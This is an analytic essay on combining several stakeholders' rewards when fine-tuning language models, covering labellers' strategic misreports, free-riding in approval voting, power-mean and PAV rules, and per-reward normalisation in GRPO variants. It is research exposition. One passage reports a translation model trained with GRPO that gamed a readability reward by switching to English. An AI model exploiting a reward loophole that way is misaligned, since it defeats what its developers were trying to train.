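A labeller can produce this report without ever favouring the response she likes less. If she chose honestly, she would pick A over B 57 percent of the time and B over C 67 percent. To make B look worthless, she picks A over B 73 percent of the time and treats B and C as equally good. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls such reports polarised. Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't help against them, because her true and false reports both already span that range.

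### What a manipulator must know, and when a lie backfires

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a false report safe if it never harms the person who makes it, whatever the others report. By the proof above, misreporting one's scale in the right direction is safe. A stakeholder needs to know only the sign of p to choose that direction, but she loses if she gets the sign wrong. At p = −1, for example, stakeholder 1's share of the model falls from 0.33 to 0.11 if she exaggerates her rate from 4 to 64.

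She must also know where the zero point is. Suppose developers add one unit to both stakeholders' rewards to keep them positive. At p = −1, honest reports give each stakeholder half the model. Without the added unit, stakeholder 1 could get two thirds of the model by reporting a rate of 1/4, but with it the same lie reduces her share to 0. The lie makes each unit of share count for less, and because her reported reward can't fall below the added 1, she gains too little weight to offset this. Her best report is a rate of about 1.9, which raises her share only from 0.50 to 0.54. In general, when developers add a constant K and p is negative, shrinking her rate helps only while her reported reward above the constant is more than K/(−p). Under maximin the added unit makes no difference, and reporting 1/4 still gets her 0.8 of the model.

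Hartman and colleagues study the division of separate goods, such as items in an inheritance, where each good goes to whoever reports the highest value for it. Reporting the maximum permitted value for every good never hurts a person and sometimes helps her, even if she knows nothing about the other people. The strategy doesn't carry over to a shared model. A person who rates every response at the maximum expresses no preference between them, so she has no influence over which one wins when the ratings are summed.

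If the rule rescales everyone's reported values to the same total, a person can raise her value for one good only by lowering it for another. Hartman and colleagues prove that with at least three goods, no false report is safe for someone who knows nothing about the others' reports. Knowing just one other report can make a false report safe. Suppose the values must add up to 10, a person's true values for three goods are 4, 3 and 3, and she knows that a rival reports 0, 5 and 5. She can't win the second or third good by reporting honestly, so she risks nothing by reporting 10, 0 and 0, and she gains if somebody else has reported 6 for the first good. If she didn't know the rival's report, she could lose a good that nobody else wanted much by reporting the same values.

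For a shared model, the risk of understating a reward depends on which response the reward is for. Sun and colleagues study training that maximises the sum of normalised rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that a group can always gain by reporting a lower reward for the response it likes least, even if it knows nothing about the other groups, provided its true reward for that response is above 0 and the trained model gives every response a nonzero probability. The lower report makes the model produce that response less often and other responses more often, and the group likes all of those at least as much.

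Marking down a compromise is riskier, because something worse may replace it. Suppose stakeholder 2's true rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1.2. With honest reports, B still wins under the sum, the product and the minimum. If stakeholder 1 again reports 1, 0 and 0, C wins under the sum and her true reward falls from 0.7 to 0. Under the product and the minimum, all three responses score 0, so the outcome depends on how developers break the tie. Reporting 0.1 for B would be safer, because B would then win under the product and the minimum, though C would still win under the sum. In the original example, 0.1 is also low enough to make A win. To be sure of gaining, she needs to know roughly how stakeholder 2 ranks A and C, and how strongly he feels about them.

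Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of strategy with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one test, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a humorous one. In another, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. The training objective was again a sum, and the researchers chose the best model from a set of blends of models each trained on a single reward. A group could subtract some of the other group's reward from its own report, which requires knowing what the other group wants, or claim to have more members. Both strategies gave the lying group a model it valued more.

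The proof about weight extends the result on group size from the sum to every finite exponent. A group of m identical members has weight m, so claiming extra members never hurts a group and often helps it. This is true even at p = 0, where reporting a false scale has no effect. Under maximin, extra members change nothing.

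## Understating satisfaction with outcomes that are already secure

A stakeholder will get some of the things she likes about a model regardless of what she reports. If everyone wants correct answers, the model will learn to give correct answers even if she falsely denies enjoying them. This lie lowers the level of her reported rewards, whereas the lies discussed so far change their scale or shape.

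Suppose two stakeholders with equal scales each get 1 unit of reward from behaviour that nobody disputes, and they divide one further unit. Stakeholder 1 gets x of it, so the true rewards are 1 + x and 2 − x. If she hides b units of her secure satisfaction, developers see 1 − b + x and 2 − x. These add up to 3 − b for every division, so any exponent below 1 makes them equal, which gives

x = (1 + b) / 2

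If she hides nothing, she gets half of the disputed unit. If she hides 0.5, she gets 0.75 of it, and the true rewards are 1.75 for her and 1.25 for him. The hidden amount has no effect at p = 1, as with an honest error of level.

The liar gains more when there are more stakeholders. If n of them divide the disputed unit, her share grows by (n − 1)/n of the amount she hides. With ten stakeholders, hiding 0.5 raises her share from 0.10 to 0.55 and lowers each of the others' shares to 0.05.

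The sudden change just below p = 1 comes from assuming that reward is linear in the share. If reward from the disputed unit instead grows with the square root of the share, hiding 0.5 of its secure reward raises stakeholder 1's share from the honest one half to 0.52 at p = 0.9, 0.61 at p = 0, 0.70 at p = −2 and 0.83 under maximin.

### Why hiding a secure reward is safe

The earlier proof about weight compared two policies, and the same method works here. Let r be stakeholder 1's true reward and G the others' combined term under the policy that is best when she is honest. Let r′ and G′ be the same quantities under the policy that is best when she hides b. With u(r) again standing for r^p / p, or log r at p = 0,

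u(r) + G ≥ u(r′) + G′

u(r′ − b) + G′ ≥ u(r − b) + G

Adding these and cancelling G and G′ leaves

u(r) − u(r − b) ≥ u(r′) − u(r′ − b)

Each side is the amount that the last b units of her reward add to the objective. For p below 1, those units add less when her reward is higher, so r′ must be at least r. Hiding satisfaction therefore never lowers her true reward, as long as she really gets the hidden b under both policies and her reported reward stays positive.

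Both stakeholders can do this. If their secure rewards are equal and they hide b1 and b2, stakeholder 1 gets (1 + b1 − b2)/2 of the disputed unit. Each does best by hiding everything, which returns them to half each. Suppose instead that stakeholder 2 has only 0.4 units of secure satisfaction. Honest reports would give him 0.8 of the disputed unit and leave both stakeholders with 1.2. If both hide everything, they get half each and end up with 1.5 and 0.9, so the worse-off stakeholder loses the compensation that a low exponent was supposed to give him.

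### Free-riding in votes on several issues

Voting theorists call this kind of understatement free-riding. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies groups that must settle several issues, each with its own options. For each issue, every voter submits an approval ballot naming the options she finds acceptable. Her satisfaction is the number of issues on which an option she approves wins. A voter free-rides if she withholds approval from a winning option she likes and it still wins.

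In their example with three voters and two issues, all three approve the same option on the first issue, but each wants a different option on the second. A poster by Lackner and colleagues gives a similar example, in which a committee planning a party agrees on the pub but not on the date. Only one of the three voters can get their preferred date, and under maximin it might be voter 1. If voter 2 then claims to dislike the pub, the only outcome that gives everyone at least one option they report approving is the pub with voter 2's date. Her true satisfaction rises from 1 to 2, and voter 1's falls from 2 to 1.

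The trick works only if the others don't try it too. If voters 2 and 3 both claim to want only the bar next door, maximin chooses that bar and voter 1's date, because everyone then has one reported success. Voters 2 and 3 actually get nothing they like, and the group loses the pub that all three wanted.

Lackner and colleagues consider two families of rules:

- A Thiele rule gives a voter's first success a weight of f(1), her second f(2) and so on, where the weights never increase, and chooses the outcome with the largest total.
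- An ordered-weighted-average rule sorts the voters from least to most satisfied, multiplies each satisfaction by a weight that depends on the voter's position in that order, and adds up the results. Maximin puts all the weight on the first position.

The utilitarian rule, which maximises total satisfaction, belongs to both families. It decides each issue separately, so denying approval on one issue can't affect another. By their Theorem 3, free-riding can succeed under every other rule in the two families, and under the sequential versions, which settle the issues one at a time.

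The proof constructs a tie that a voter can break by lying. Its example has two issues and four voters, and uses proportional approval voting (PAV), the Thiele rule with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Everyone wants option A on the first issue. On the second, voters 1 and 2 want B and voters 3 and 4 want A. Choosing A and then B scores 5, as does choosing A twice, and the tie-breaking order favours A, so A wins both issues. Suppose voter 1 instead claims to want B on the first issue. A still wins there with three approvals, but getting B on the second issue would now count as her first success, with a weight of 1 instead of 1/2. A followed by B now scores 4.5 and A twice scores 4, so she gets the option she really wants on both issues. For other Thiele rules, the proof adds enough unanimous issues to reach a point where the weight drops. For ordered weighted averages, the lie moves the voter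 to a position in the order that has a higher weight.

The theorem shows only that free-riding succeeds in at least one election, not that such elections are common. Lackner and colleagues call free-riding "largely unavoidable" in the 2023 version and, more cautiously, "often possible" in the journal version.

### Proportional approval voting and the Nash product

PAV matters for reward aggregation because it is the discrete analogue of the Nash product. At p = 0, the marginal weight on a person's reward r is proportional to 1/r, and PAV likewise gives a voter's j-th success a weight of 1/j. *COWPEA (Candidates Optimally Weighted in Proportional Election using Approval voting)* (2023) explains that the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/s approaches ln s plus a constant of about 0.577 as s grows, so PAV comes close to maximising the sum of logarithms, which is equivalent to maximising the Nash product.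 *Approval-Based Apportionment* (2026) proves that when outcomes can be divided as finely as one likes, PAV becomes the rule that maximises the Nash product. *Harm Ratio* (2024) found that the two rules gave similar results on data from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money.

PAV and the Nash product differ most for people who get nothing. A voter with no successes adds 0 to the PAV score but makes the Nash product 0. Lackner and colleagues describe 100 voters deciding four issues, of whom 66 always want a, 33 always want b and one always wants c. The utilitarian rule chooses a four times, PAV chooses a three times and b once, and leximin chooses a twice, b once and c once. The Nash product would give the same result as leximin here, since any outcome without c has a product of 0.

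### When free-riding backfires

Lackner and colleagues prove that free-riding never hurts the free-rider under leximin, but leave open whether this extends to other rules that optimise over all issues at once. The comparison of two policies above seems to show that it does for Thiele rules. The option the free-rider denies approving wins whether or not she lies, so the lie lowers her reported satisfaction by one success under both outcomes. With a fixed tie-breaking order, the new outcome can't be worse for her.

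Understating satisfaction is riskier under sequential rules because they decide each issue without considering later ones. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five voters and five issues under sequential maximin. Voter 1 wins three issues if she votes honestly. If she denies liking the unanimous choice on issue 2, the rule treats her as the only voter with no wins and gives her issue 3. But voters 2 and 3 lose that issue, which leaves them tied with her for the fewest wins in the rule's count. On issues 4 and 5, no option satisfies all three, ties are broken against her, and she finishes with two wins. Similar examples exist for every sequential Thiele rule except the utilitarian one.

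Under any of these rules, she may also be wrong that the outcome is secure. Sinay and Gonen (2026), in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, calculate how many other ballots a voter must know to rule out this risk when n voters elect a k-member committee by PAV. She can safely leave a candidate off her ballot if she knows that about n/k others approve of that candidate. With 1,000 voters and ten seats, knowing 100 ballots can be enough, but a voter who knows 89 or fewer can never free-ride safely. The number of ballots she must know falls as the committee gets larger.

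Sinay and Gonen also propose a rule with weights d/(j + d − 1), which is PAV at d = 1 and approaches the utilitarian rule as d grows. It works like adding d − 1 successes to everyone's total before applying PAV, so hiding one success changes a voter's weight less. At d = 5, a voter in the same election would need to know more than 262 ballots. However, this protection weakens the guarantee for minorities, because a group now needs 500 like-minded voters instead of 100 to be sure of a seat.

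Some such drawback is hard to avoid. Sinay and Gonen cite Peters's proof that no committee rule based on approval ballots is both strategyproof and even minimally proportional. The final definition of strategyproofness in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021) requires only that voters cannot gain by leaving approved candidates off their ballots, so the impossibility holds even if free-riding is the only manipulation considered.

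### How hard it is to find a profitable lie

A free-rider has to work out what would happen if she lied. Lackner and colleagues prove that for nearly all the rules they consider that optimise over all issues at once, finding the winner of an issue is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as elections grow. Even if a voter has been told that her favourite wins, deciding whether it would still win without her support is NP-hard or similarly hard.

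Sequential rules make winners easy to compute, and a voter who knows all the ballots can easily check the effect of any particular lie. But deciding whether any combination of lies would raise her satisfaction is NP-complete for sequential PAV and sequential maximin. Lackner and colleagues acknowledge that modern solvers can often handle such problems, but argue that free-riding is attractive because it looks simple, and that a voter with that much computing power has no reason to limit herself to free-riding.

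Their simulations estimate the risk for a voter who free-rides anyway. The researchers placed 20 voters at random in a square and drew four new candidates for each of 20 issues. Each voter approved the nearest candidate and any others at most 20 percent farther away. In 1,000 such elections, they tried every possible free-ride on a single issue under sequential rules and recorded whether it raised, lowered or did not change the voter's satisfaction.

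The Thiele rules in the simulation weighted the i-th success by i^(−x). Since the marginal weight in a power mean is proportional to r^(p−1), x corresponds to inequality aversion, 1 − p. The rules therefore range from the average at x = 0, through PAV at x = 1, towards leximin. As x rose, more voters could gain by free-riding, and more could hurt themselves by doing so. Lackner and Skowron's survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) likewise reports that the committee rules most favourable to small groups are the easiest to manipulate.

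For each voter, Lackner and colleagues calculated the share of issues on which free-riding would hurt her, out of those on which it would either hurt or help. The average was 3.7 percent for sequential PAV and 17.2 percent for sequential leximin. They call this risk considerable. It seems a weak deterrent, at least under PAV, where free-riding that affects a voter helps her more than 96 percent of the time on average, though the higher risk under leximin might make a cautious voter hesitate.

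### From issues to prompts

Lackner and colleagues studied votes, not training, so applying these results to language models is an inference. In the analogy, prompts are issues, responses are options, and a stakeholder's satisfaction is her expected return over all prompts. A labeller who wants thorough answers on contested prompts could label factual ones at random, as if she liked correct and incorrect answers equally. Other people's labels would keep the model accurate, but her estimated satisfaction would drop, so her weight on contested prompts would rise.

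How much she can hide this way depends on where developers put the zero point. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 unit more to her than an incorrect one. If developers set the worse answer to zero, the coin hides the full unit. If they make the two rewards sum to zero, it hides half a unit. If they count gains over a base policy that already answers correctly, there is nothing to hide, though she could still deny benefiting from any improvement that training brings. (Baselines computed from her own report raise a separate problem, which belongs with the Nash product.)

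Rewards are also graded, whereas approval is all or nothing, so a stakeholder can understate their satisfaction by a small amount that nobody would notice. In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) use a model closer to graded rewards, in which people assign any value to each option on each issue and the rule maximises the Nash product. They study the rule's fairness but not free-riding.

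The computational barrier probably protects language models less than it protects elections. Much of the difficulty comes from having to pick a single winner on each issue. A language model can mix responses with any probabilities, and standard methods can quickly find the mixture with the highest power mean of expected returns when the list of responses is manageable. Mixing also removes the sharp line between winning and losing. Under the usual training penalty, a labeller who answers by coin toss may make correct answers slightly less likely instead of leaving their probability unchanged.

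But reward models generalise, which makes free-riding harder. Lackner and colleagues assume that a voter's preferences on different issues are independent. A reward model fitted to shared traits may instead predict from the coin tosses that a labeller doesn't care about accuracy on any prompt. Her preference for accuracy would then be ignored on contested prompts where it matters to her. However, free-riders in small groups risk being found out by people who know them, and that risk hardly applies to anonymous annotators.

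Free-riding works because the liar still enjoys the outcomes she claims to dislike. *Fair mixing* (2017) proves that, in a model with approval ballots and random outcomes, the egalitarian rule becomes strategyproof if the organisers can exclude people from the outcomes they say they dislike. A club, for instance, can keep members out of a meeting they claimed they couldn't attend. Developers could do something similar with features they can switch off for individual users, but not with model behaviour that is the same for everyone.

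Free-riding across prompts works only if developers add up each stakeholder's rewards before applying the power mean. If they compute the power mean for each prompt first and then average, a false report on one prompt gives no extra weight on another, for the same reason that the utilitarian rule is immune. But then a stakeholder who loses on one contested prompt gets no compensation on the next. She can also still understate her satisfaction with the accuracy of a single response to gain influence over its tone.

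## Putting rewards on a common scale before aggregation

Many of the problems so far come from differences in scale, whether real, mistaken or invented. Developers can remove these differences by normalising, or rescaling each stakeholder's rewards to a common range, sum or variance before combining them. The table applies the four usual methods to rewards of 10, 8 and 6 for three responses, and then to the same rewards with 10 added to each. In the formulas, min, max, sum, mean and sd (standard deviation) refer to one stakeholder's rewards for all the responses being compared.

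| Normalisation | Formula | 10, 8, 6 become | 20, 18, 16 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 0 to 1 | (r − min) / (max − min) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Maximum 1 | r / max | 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 1, 0.9, 0.8 |
| Sum 1 | r / sum | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |
| Unit variance | (r − mean) / sd | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

Multiplying all of a stakeholder's rewards by the same positive number changes none of these results. Adding a constant doesn't change the range or unit-variance results, but it changes the other two. Since comparisons don't fix the zero point, range and unit variance are better suited to rewards fitted to comparisons.

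Normalising to unit variance produces negative numbers, which a power mean can't handle in general, so developers use this method with sums. Range normalisation gives each stakeholder's least favourite response a 0. If developers score single responses using a power mean with an exponent of 0 or below, each stakeholder can veto the response she likes least, even if she likes it almost as much as the others.

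### Equal shares in the sharing example

In the sharing example, stakeholder 1 gets at most a1, when she has the whole model, and stakeholder 2 gets at most a2. Dividing each reward by its attainable maximum leaves x and 1 − x, whatever a1 and a2 are, so an equal split is best at every exponent p below 1. At p = 1, all divisions have the same total, so the tie-breaking rule decides.

After normalisation, stakeholder 1's share no longer depends on the exponent p when a1 = 4 and a2 = 1. Without normalisation, it falls from the whole model at p = 1 to a fifth of it under maximin. A stakeholder who gets only 0.01 units per unit of share receives half the model under maximin after normalisation, instead of 99.75 percent. Normalisation also cancels differences in how carefully people label, to the extent that these differences rescale their fitted rewards.

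Rescaling rewards also helps when a stakeholder has a low ceiling. Stakeholder 2 in the earlier example could never get more than 0.1, so maximin scored a reward of 0.1 for stakeholder 1 the same as a reward of 0.9. If each reward is divided by that stakeholder's maximum, both stakeholders reach 91 percent when stakeholder 2 has one eleventh of the model and stakeholder 1 has the rest, and maximin selects that division. In another example, at p = −2, raising one person from 0.09 to her ceiling of 0.1 justified cutting ten other people's rewards from 1 to 0.55. After rescaling, the same gain justifies cutting them only to about 0.99, if 1 is the most they can get.

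However, normalisation removes real differences in need along with the false ones. Someone who relies on the model to manage her medication gets the same half share as someone who wants livelier small talk. Normalisation may also remove the compensation for someone who starts out badly off. When the two stakeholders' rewards were 1 + x and 0.1 + (1 − x), any exponent below 1 gave stakeholder 2 a 95 percent share. After range normalisation he gets 50 percent, because subtracting the minimum removes the difference in starting points. Dividing by the maximum instead keeps part of that difference, and maximin then gives him about 65 percent.

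Giving everyone's reward the same maximum also doesn't guarantee equal shares if rewards grow differently as shares increase. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a bargaining example in which one party's utility equals its share and the other's equals its share raised to the power 2/5, so both utilities run from 0 to 1. The first party gets 78 percent of the resource when the sum of utilities is maximized, 71 percent when the product is maximized, and 65 percent under maximin. The second party gets less because it is easier to satisfy, since a 22 percent share already gives it 54 percent of its maximum utility.

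### Counting gains against what each person could have had

Economists call the sum of range-normalised utilities relative utilitarianism. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives it as the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Arrow had proved that no rule for combining preferences can satisfy all the original axioms, though each is reasonable. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

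*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) shows why one might weaken Arrow's condition. Suppose one person values options f, g and h at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. Option h is nearly ideal for both people when α is close to 1, and nearly the worst for both when α is close to 0. Arrow's condition forces society to rank h in the same place either way, because nobody's ranking has changed. Dhillon and Mertens's weaker condition lets society's ranking depend on α. It only stops that ranking from changing because of redundant options, which are those that everyone finds exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options.

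Peitler and Schlag illustrate how relative utilitarianism can change a decision. A monopolist sells to students and adults, and a policymaker may forbid it to charge them different prices. A single price would raise the total consumer surplus (the value of the goods to buyers beyond what they pay) from $71,250 to $82,500. But the students' surplus would drop from 25 percent of its maximum to about 6 percent, while the adults' would rise from 25 percent to about 33 percent. If there are equally many students and adults, separate prices rank higher under relative utilitarianism. Students have much less to gain in dollars, but they would lose a larger share of their maximum surplus than adults would gain of theirs. Group size still matters after normalisation, and the single price ranks higher if students make up less than about 29 percent of the buyers.

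An egalitarian can apply leximin to the normalised utilities instead of adding them. Sprumont derived this relative egalitarian rule from axioms in 2013. For two people, the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution serves a similar purpose. It measures each person's gain relative to what they would have without an agreement, and chooses the efficient outcome that gives both people the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the sharing example, each person again gets half.

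Peitler and Schlag object that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution conflicts with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. The solution ranks an even coin toss between the options above either option for certain, but a planner who obeys the axioms can't rank a lottery above all of its possible outcomes. The objection is serious for a single decision, where one of the two people ends up with nothing. It seems weaker for a model that answers thousands of prompts, since mixing responses then gives both people something.

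Minimax regret also compares each person's reward with the highest she could attain, but by subtraction. The difference is her regret, and the rule makes the largest regret as small as possible. Adding a constant to someone's rewards doesn't change her regret, so the rule needs no zero point, but it does depend on the scale of the rewards. In the sharing example, the regrets are 4 × (1 − x) and x, which are equal at x = 0.8. Minimax regret therefore gives four fifths of the model to stakeholder 1, whereas maximin gave four fifths to stakeholder 2. Minimax regret protects the person with the most to lose rather than the one with the least reward, so a stakeholder can gain by exaggerating the scale of her rewards. Dividing each person's regret by the range of her rewards removes this advantage. Minimising the largest of these relative regrets is the same as applying maximin to range-normalised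 rewards.

Aziz points out that a normalised sum is useful even to someone who rejects every comparison between people. If a policy achieves 90 percent of the highest possible normalised total, no other policy can give everyone at least one-ninth (about 11 percent) more reward and somebody more than that, because its total would exceed the highest possible one. This remains true if we rescale anybody's rewards afterwards.

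### How the menu changes the scale

The range of a stakeholder's rewards depends on which responses are being compared. Suppose stakeholder 1's rewards for responses A, B and C are 10, 8 and 6. After range normalisation these become 1, 0.5 and 0. If we add a response D that is worth 0 to her, they become 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 although her original rewards for A and B haven't changed.

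This can change which response wins. The table adds a second stakeholder, who prefers B.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of stakeholder 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Reward of stakeholder 2 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Stakeholder 1, normalised without D | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | not on the menu |
| Stakeholder 1, normalised with D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2, normalised with or without D | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

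A wins without D, with a total of 1.7 against 1.5 for B, but adding D makes B win with 1.8 against 1.7. This switch happens at every exponent up to 1, because A and B each give one stakeholder a normalised reward of 1, so the option with the higher reward for the other stakeholder wins. Yet D is irrelevant to the choice, since both stakeholders prefer A to it.

A developer who wanted A could reverse the result again by adding a response that stakeholder 2 rates at −10. That would double stakeholder 2's range and halve his gap between A and B to 0.15, which is less than her 0.2. This can also happen by accident. If the sampled responses include one that a group finds deeply offensive, that group's other preferences will count for less.

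*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) recalls that Arrow criticised the sum of 0-to-1 utilities in 1951 for this kind of dependence, calling the rule "extremely unsatisfactory". The paper's own rule measures each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the outcomes that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off, so adding or removing dominated responses such as D has no effect.

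But the frontier can be very small. In the example it contains only A, B and mixtures of them, because C is also worse than A for both stakeholders. Each stakeholder's range is then the gap between their rewards for A and B. Rescaling makes both gaps 1, so A and B tie. The same tie occurs whenever two stakeholders disagree about the only two undominated responses, however strongly one of them feels.

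Peitler and Schlag take a different view of which options to normalise over. They use an example from Pearce about five children in a kindergarten. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we normalise over these two options alone, each child has one option worth 1 and one worth 0, so x wins by four to one. Normalising gives a sensible result only if the range also includes outcomes in which the other four children die. The extra toy is then worth a tiny fraction of each of their ranges, and y wins.

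Peitler and Schlag derive from axioms both normalisation over the menu and normalisation over every possible option in a given setting. They recommend the menu for bargaining, where people would never accept some of the other options, and the full setting for public policy, where a planner makes many decisions that should be consistent. The full setting also seems better for training a shared model, because the sampled responses vary from prompt to prompt. Developers would still have to decide which responses are possible, and Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who tailors the context to each case can justify almost any choice.

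Developers could instead fix two reference responses, one good and one bad, and give them values of 1 and 0 for everyone. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes this more general form of the proposal, and remarks that critics have attacked 0-to-1 utilities almost as often as others have used them. With fixed references, the scale would not change with the menu of responses. However, if a stakeholder saw little difference between the two references, the scaling would greatly magnify their rewards for other responses, so the choice between the references would have to matter to everyone.

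### False reports after normalisation

If a stakeholder reports c times her true rewards, her range and every difference between her rewards are multiplied by c. Range normalisation divides the differences by the range, so c cancels, as it does with the other three methods. The exaggeration and understatement that gave weight c^p therefore have no effect at any exponent, provided she multiplies all her rewards by the same factor.

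A stakeholder can still change her range by lying about a single response. In the example with D, stakeholder 1 can claim that D is worth 6 to her instead of 0. Her range then falls back to 4, her gap between A and B returns to 0.5, and A wins. By pretending not to mind a response she hates, she gains influence over the choice among the others, and the lie does her no harm as long as D has no chance of being chosen.

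Which lie helps a stakeholder depends on how rewards are normalised. If rewards must sum to 1, calling D worth 6 raises her total and narrows the gap, so she does better to understate C. If developers divide by the maximum, she can claim that some response F, which nobody else would tolerate, is worth 20 to her. This lowers her normalised rewards for A, B and C from 1, 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which doubles her weight at p = −1 by the c^p rule. Any stakeholder who can set her own maximum can therefore regain the advantage that normalisation was meant to remove.

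Normalisation also does not undo misreports that change the relative spacing of a stakeholder's rewards for the main contenders. In the three-response example, stakeholder 1 made A win by reporting less than 0.4 for the compromise B, and the threshold stays at 0.4 under all four normalisations. A report of 1, 0.4 and 0 is stakeholder 2's report of 0.4, 1 and 0 with the first two values swapped, so any method that treats the two stakeholders alike must produce a tie at that threshold.

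Normalisation makes some lies slightly riskier. In the division of separate goods that Hartman and colleagues study, a person must know one other person's report before she can lie safely when reports are normalised. Hartman and colleagues also construct a fair allocation rule under which she would have to know everyone else's report, but this rule works only if reports are neither normalised nor capped.

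For a shared model, range voting is a closer comparison. Each voter scores every candidate between 0 and 1, and the highest total wins, so honest voters who use the whole scale produce the relative utilitarian result. Suppose 60 of 100 voters value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other 40 value them at 0.1, 1 and 0. With honest scores, B beats A 94 to 64. But if the 60 exaggerate by giving B a 0, A wins 64 to 40. Each of the 60 gains 0.1, and each of the 40 loses 0.9. Even if the 40 respond by giving A a 0, A still wins 60 to 40.

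Once everyone overstates, the vote between the two front-runners becomes a simple majority vote, and the scores no longer show how strongly people prefer one to the other. As before, marking down a compromise can backfire, here if C has a serious chance of winning. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning game, discussed in the section on truthful training methods, also starts from normalised rewards, and groups can still gain by lying.

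### Normalising several rewards in language-model training

Engineers have recently begun normalising rewards for a practical reason. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. When there are several rewards, developers have usually added them up and then normalised the total.

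Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that this lets the reward with the larger variance dominate. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. For standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Their alternative normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

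advantage = sum over rewards i of (r_i − mean of r_i) / (sd of r_i)

Both correlations are then 0.71, and rescaling or shifting any of the rewards changes nothing.

In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had switched from Japanese to English, which the readability measure scored as very easy. Normalising each reward separately gave scores of 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

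The results for Chinese were similar. The original model failed to write Chinese in 14.7 percent of its translations. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 68.7 percent, and separate normalisation lowered it to 5.6 percent. However, adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language cut the failure rate under ordinary GRPO to 1.2 percent. The unequal variances did so much damage because one of the rewards also had a loophole.

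Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately, but mainly to preserve information. Suppose there are two responses and two criteria, and the first response fails both. Ordinary GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one criterion or both. With separate normalisation, the second response's advantage is twice as large if it passes both as it is if it passes one. After summing the normalised rewards, GDPO normalises the total over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

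The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was either 0 or 1.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The wider range of the correctness reward can't fully explain the 0 percent, because ordinary GRPO added up the same two rewards on the same scales and still learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

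In *Two is better than one* (2026), combining two rewards before normalising them let one dominate the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalises three image-quality rewards separately, using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch.

The rewards in these experiments stand for criteria such as accuracy and format, not for people, so applying the results to stakeholders requires inference, though one result carries over fairly directly. In a test on mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for answers below a length limit. Keeping answers short was much easier, and the model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness at first declined. This happened with both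 GDPO and GRPO. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. A common scale therefore doesn't stop a model from satisfying an undemanding stakeholder before a demanding one.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but so did the share of overlong answers, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The equivalent for stakeholders would be to count one person's satisfaction only once another's is high enough, which would give the second person strict priority.

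Normalising each stakeholder's rewards separately also works against egalitarian aims when a stakeholder is nearly satisfied. Suppose she accepts 15 of 16 sampled responses. The one she rejects is 3.75 standard deviations below her average, whereas if she rejected half, each rejected response would be only about one standard deviation below it. Her normalised rewards keep the same variance, and so the same influence, until she accepts all 16. A power mean with a low exponent would instead give her less weight as her satisfaction rose.

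Two directly opposed stakeholders can cancel each other out. In the sharing example, one stakeholder's unit-variance reward is always the negative of the other's, so the two sum to zero and don't push the model in either direction. Ichihara and colleagues saw something similar when they combined a reward model that prefers long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. The normalised method stayed close to the original model, which they regard as the right outcome for conflicting objectives. Staying close is acceptable if the original model is a fair compromise, but it preserves any bias the model already has.

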